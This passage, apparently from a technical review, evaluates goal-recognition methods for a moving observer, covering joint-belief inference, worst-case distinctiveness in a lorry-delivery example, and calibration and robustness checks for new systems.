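| Large, 10 cells | 0.06 / 12% / 0.40 | 0.08 / 16% / 0.43 | 0.22 / 60% / 0.69 | 0.12 / 30% / 0.54 |

Both methods that keep the joint belief beat both passive methods on every measure in every setting. In the hardest setting, tree search succeeds half as often as the greedy method, so Zhang and colleagues' description of the two as comparable is fair for most of the table but not for that setting.

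In that setting, tree search recognises goals about as early as the greedy method when it succeeds. Convergence divided by success rate is 0.40 for tree search and 0.37 for greedy. But tree search often fails. If it had assigned probability 1 to the right goal in 30% of cases and left the prior unchanged in the rest, its final probability for the right goal would have averaged 0.53. The actual average is 0.54. Other mixtures would give the same average, but this one suggests that the observer often never found the actor.

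This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that a search of about four steps was too shallow. They suggest limiting how many branches the search opens so it can go deeper with the same computation, but they didn't test whether a deeper search closes the gap. Running the search with more than 100 simulations per move would be a simple way to test this.

With 50 cases per setting, the smaller differences may be due to chance. A success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the true margin may be wider because the cases share ten layouts. The gap between 60% and 30% is still probably real. In the small, easy setting, the convergence scores are 0.39 and 0.35. If convergence typically varies by 0.3 from case to case, an average over 50 cases has a standard error of about 0.04, which is as large as the gap between those scores.

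### Giving both methods the same observations

The methods compared above move differently and so see different things, which means those results don't show how much the joint belief helps by itself. Zhang and colleagues' test with identical observations, described earlier, removes this difference. The joint update had higher convergence in all 24 combinations of method and setting.

The observations from random viewing provide the cleanest comparison because neither kind of inference influenced what the observer saw. The greedy method and tree search used the joint belief to choose where to look, which might have favoured views that suited the joint update better than the passive recogniser. With random viewing, the joint update still did better than the passive recogniser.

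The passive recogniser is a weak baseline, though. It ignores non-detections, and its goal probabilities don't change until the second sighting. After a single sighting, even of the actor standing on a candidate goal, it still gives each goal 33%. These limitations and the different actor models may explain some of the joint update's lead.

A third version would separate these effects. It would run the joint update but give "not observed" a probability of 1 in every actor state, so that every non-detection is treated as a missing report. Any difference between the third version and the full update would come from the non-detections, while any difference between the third version and the passive recogniser would come from the actor model and the way each method uses sightings.

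The experiment also made non-detections unusually informative, because the sensor never missed an actor in view. With a less reliable sensor, non-detections would be weaker evidence and the joint belief's advantage would probably shrink. The actor's moves never failed either. However, the actor model was deliberately inaccurate, which makes the result more convincing. All the cases were walks across a grid, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as cooking or assembly, where the hidden state is harder to describe.

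### When goals can't be told apart early

Even a perfect observer has to wait to recognise the goal if the actor would behave the same way under several goals. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions*, measure this delay by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an actor can take before the observed part of its path reveals its goal. Despite the name, a high value means the goals are hard to distinguish. If the observer sees every action, worst-case distinctiveness is the length of the longest opening sequence of actions that plans for different goals share, which is how *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it.

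Keren and colleagues give the example of a lorry at location 1 with parcels 1 and 2 beside it and parcel 3 at location 2. The first possible goal is to take parcel 1 to location 2 and the other two parcels to location 3. The second is to take parcel 1 to location 3 and bring parcel 3 back to location 1. The lorry always follows an optimal plan.

If the observer sees everything, worst-case distinctiveness is 1. Both goals require loading parcel 1, but the next action is either to load parcel 2, which reveals the first goal, or to drive off, which reveals the second. If a roof hides all the loading and unloading, the observer sees only the lorry driving from location 1 to 2 to 3, as it would under either goal. Only the drive back to location 1 would reveal the second goal. A lorry with the first goal can therefore finish all eight actions without revealing its goal, and worst-case distinctiveness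 rises to 8. A single sensor on parcel 2 brings it back to 1.

In a larger set of such delivery problems, hiding the loading and unloading raised the average from 3.77 to 4.87 steps. Making up to four hidden actions visible lowered it to 3.9. An observer that can move may get a similar benefit by going to watch the loading bay, without installing anything.

This measure assumes that the observer can't tell a hidden action from a pause. An observer that receives a report at every step may do better. The lorry loads two parcels before leaving under the first goal and one under the second, so if every action took one step and the lorry never paused, its departure time would reveal the goal.

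A stretch of actions shared by both goals can also contain some evidence about which one the lorry has. With the first goal, the lorry may load either parcel first, but with the second it has to start with parcel 1. If a lorry with the first goal picks the order at random, seeing the lorry load parcel 1 first doubles the odds on the second goal. An observer learns nothing only if what it sees is equally probable under every goal.

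Goals that share early steps limit the convergence an honest observer can reach. Suppose three equally likely goals share the first 12 steps of a 20-step journey, and the actor behaves identically under each. The observer should give each goal a 33% probability until step 13, so convergence can't exceed 7/20 = 0.35.

An overconfident observer can score higher. Suppose it picks one of the three goals at the start, gives it 90%, and corrects itself at step 13 if it was wrong. It scores 1 when its first pick is right, which happens a third of the time, and 0.35 otherwise. Its average is 0.57, although it knows no more than the honest observer. To interpret convergence, readers therefore also need a measure of whether the observer's confidence is justified, and Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

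### Checks for a new system

An observer is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, across all the time steps at which it gives some goal a probability between 80% and 90%, that goal should be the true one about 85% of the time. Checking the steps with the actor in view separately from those without is useful, since overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in the other.

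A quicker check uses the reward from earlier, Σ b(g)², which is the probability the observer should assign to the true goal on average if its beliefs are well calibrated. Its average over many episodes should therefore match the average probability the observer actually assigned to the true goal. If the first average is 0.85 and the second is 0.70, the observer is overconfident. The Brier score and the confident-and-wrong rate also penalise unjustified confidence. Anschel and Keren point out that common motion-forecasting scores don't penalise it, because they evaluate only the best of several predicted paths.

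The next check is how well the observer recognises goals when its model of the actor is wrong. Test actors should come from a different process than the one the observer assumes, as the private cost maps did, and they should pursue each goal in several ways. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests another simple test, which adds two stray actions that take the actor away from its goal and two that bring it back. According to the paper, most recognisers based on planning can't easily handle this, because they treat the path as an impossible plan for the true goal. Zhang, Ip and colleagues write that a probabilistic recogniser can "degrade gracefully" when its model is wrong.

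How well an observer appears to handle a detour depends on the score. In the epsilon-greedy model from earlier, one step can shift the odds between two goals by a factor of 17. If the observer gives the true goal a probability of 90% and the actor then takes two stray steps that are the best ones for a rival goal, that probability falls to 3%. It returns to 90% after the two steps back, so the final probability is unaffected. But if the detour takes up steps 10 to 13 of a 20-step episode, convergence can't exceed 0.35, even if the observer had recognised the goal at step 4. Reporting both scores shows that the observer recovers but would have misled anyone who relied on it at step 11.

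A tester should also remove the true goal from the list. In the test by Anschel and Keren described earlier, even the most cautious method ended up giving a wrong goal an average probability of 80%, so a low top probability is not a reliable sign that the true goal is missing. The tester should check whether something else reveals this, such as a run of very small values of Zₜ or a rising probability of "some other goal".

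A program that deletes unlikely goals to save time can also delete the true goal during an episode. Vered and Kaminka's program can drop a goal when the actor's heading differs by more than 120 degrees from the planned path to it. They warn that after a mistaken deletion, the program won't return the right answer even when given the rest of the path. In the later work by Vered, Pereira and colleagues, a version that used landmarks to delete goals performed best overall but was less reliable than the version that kept every goal. Test paths should therefore include some that turn sharply away from the goal before reaching it.

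Anschel and Keren tested the opposite problem by adding six irrelevant goals to a list of two. Their method's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, and its average confidence in its top goal fell from 91% to 60%. A planner relying on the method would need that drop in confidence. The Kalman filters stayed 100% confident. The published confident-and-wrong rate for the same test is 30%, which is again higher than the error rate (25%), so the exact figures call for some caution.

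The last check is a long period without a sighting. If the tester switches the sensor off and tells the observer, the goal probabilities should not change, however long the gap lasts. Any drift comes from a programming error or an approximation such as resampling.

When the sensor is on but doesn't detect the actor, the goal probabilities should change by the right amount. To check this, the tester can simulate many actors using the observer's own models and keep only those that the sensor would have missed throughout. The share of these actors with each goal should match the observer's goal probabilities. This catches errors in the update but not in the sensor model, which needs a test with the real sensor. Small errors in the sensor model grow quickly during a long gap. If the sensor misses a visible actor 20% of the time but the observer assumes 5%, each miss makes the odds that the actor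 is there four times too low. After five independent misses, the odds are about 1,000 times too low. The test should therefore end with the actor reappearing somewhere the observer had nearly ruled out, to measure how many sightings the observer needs to recover.
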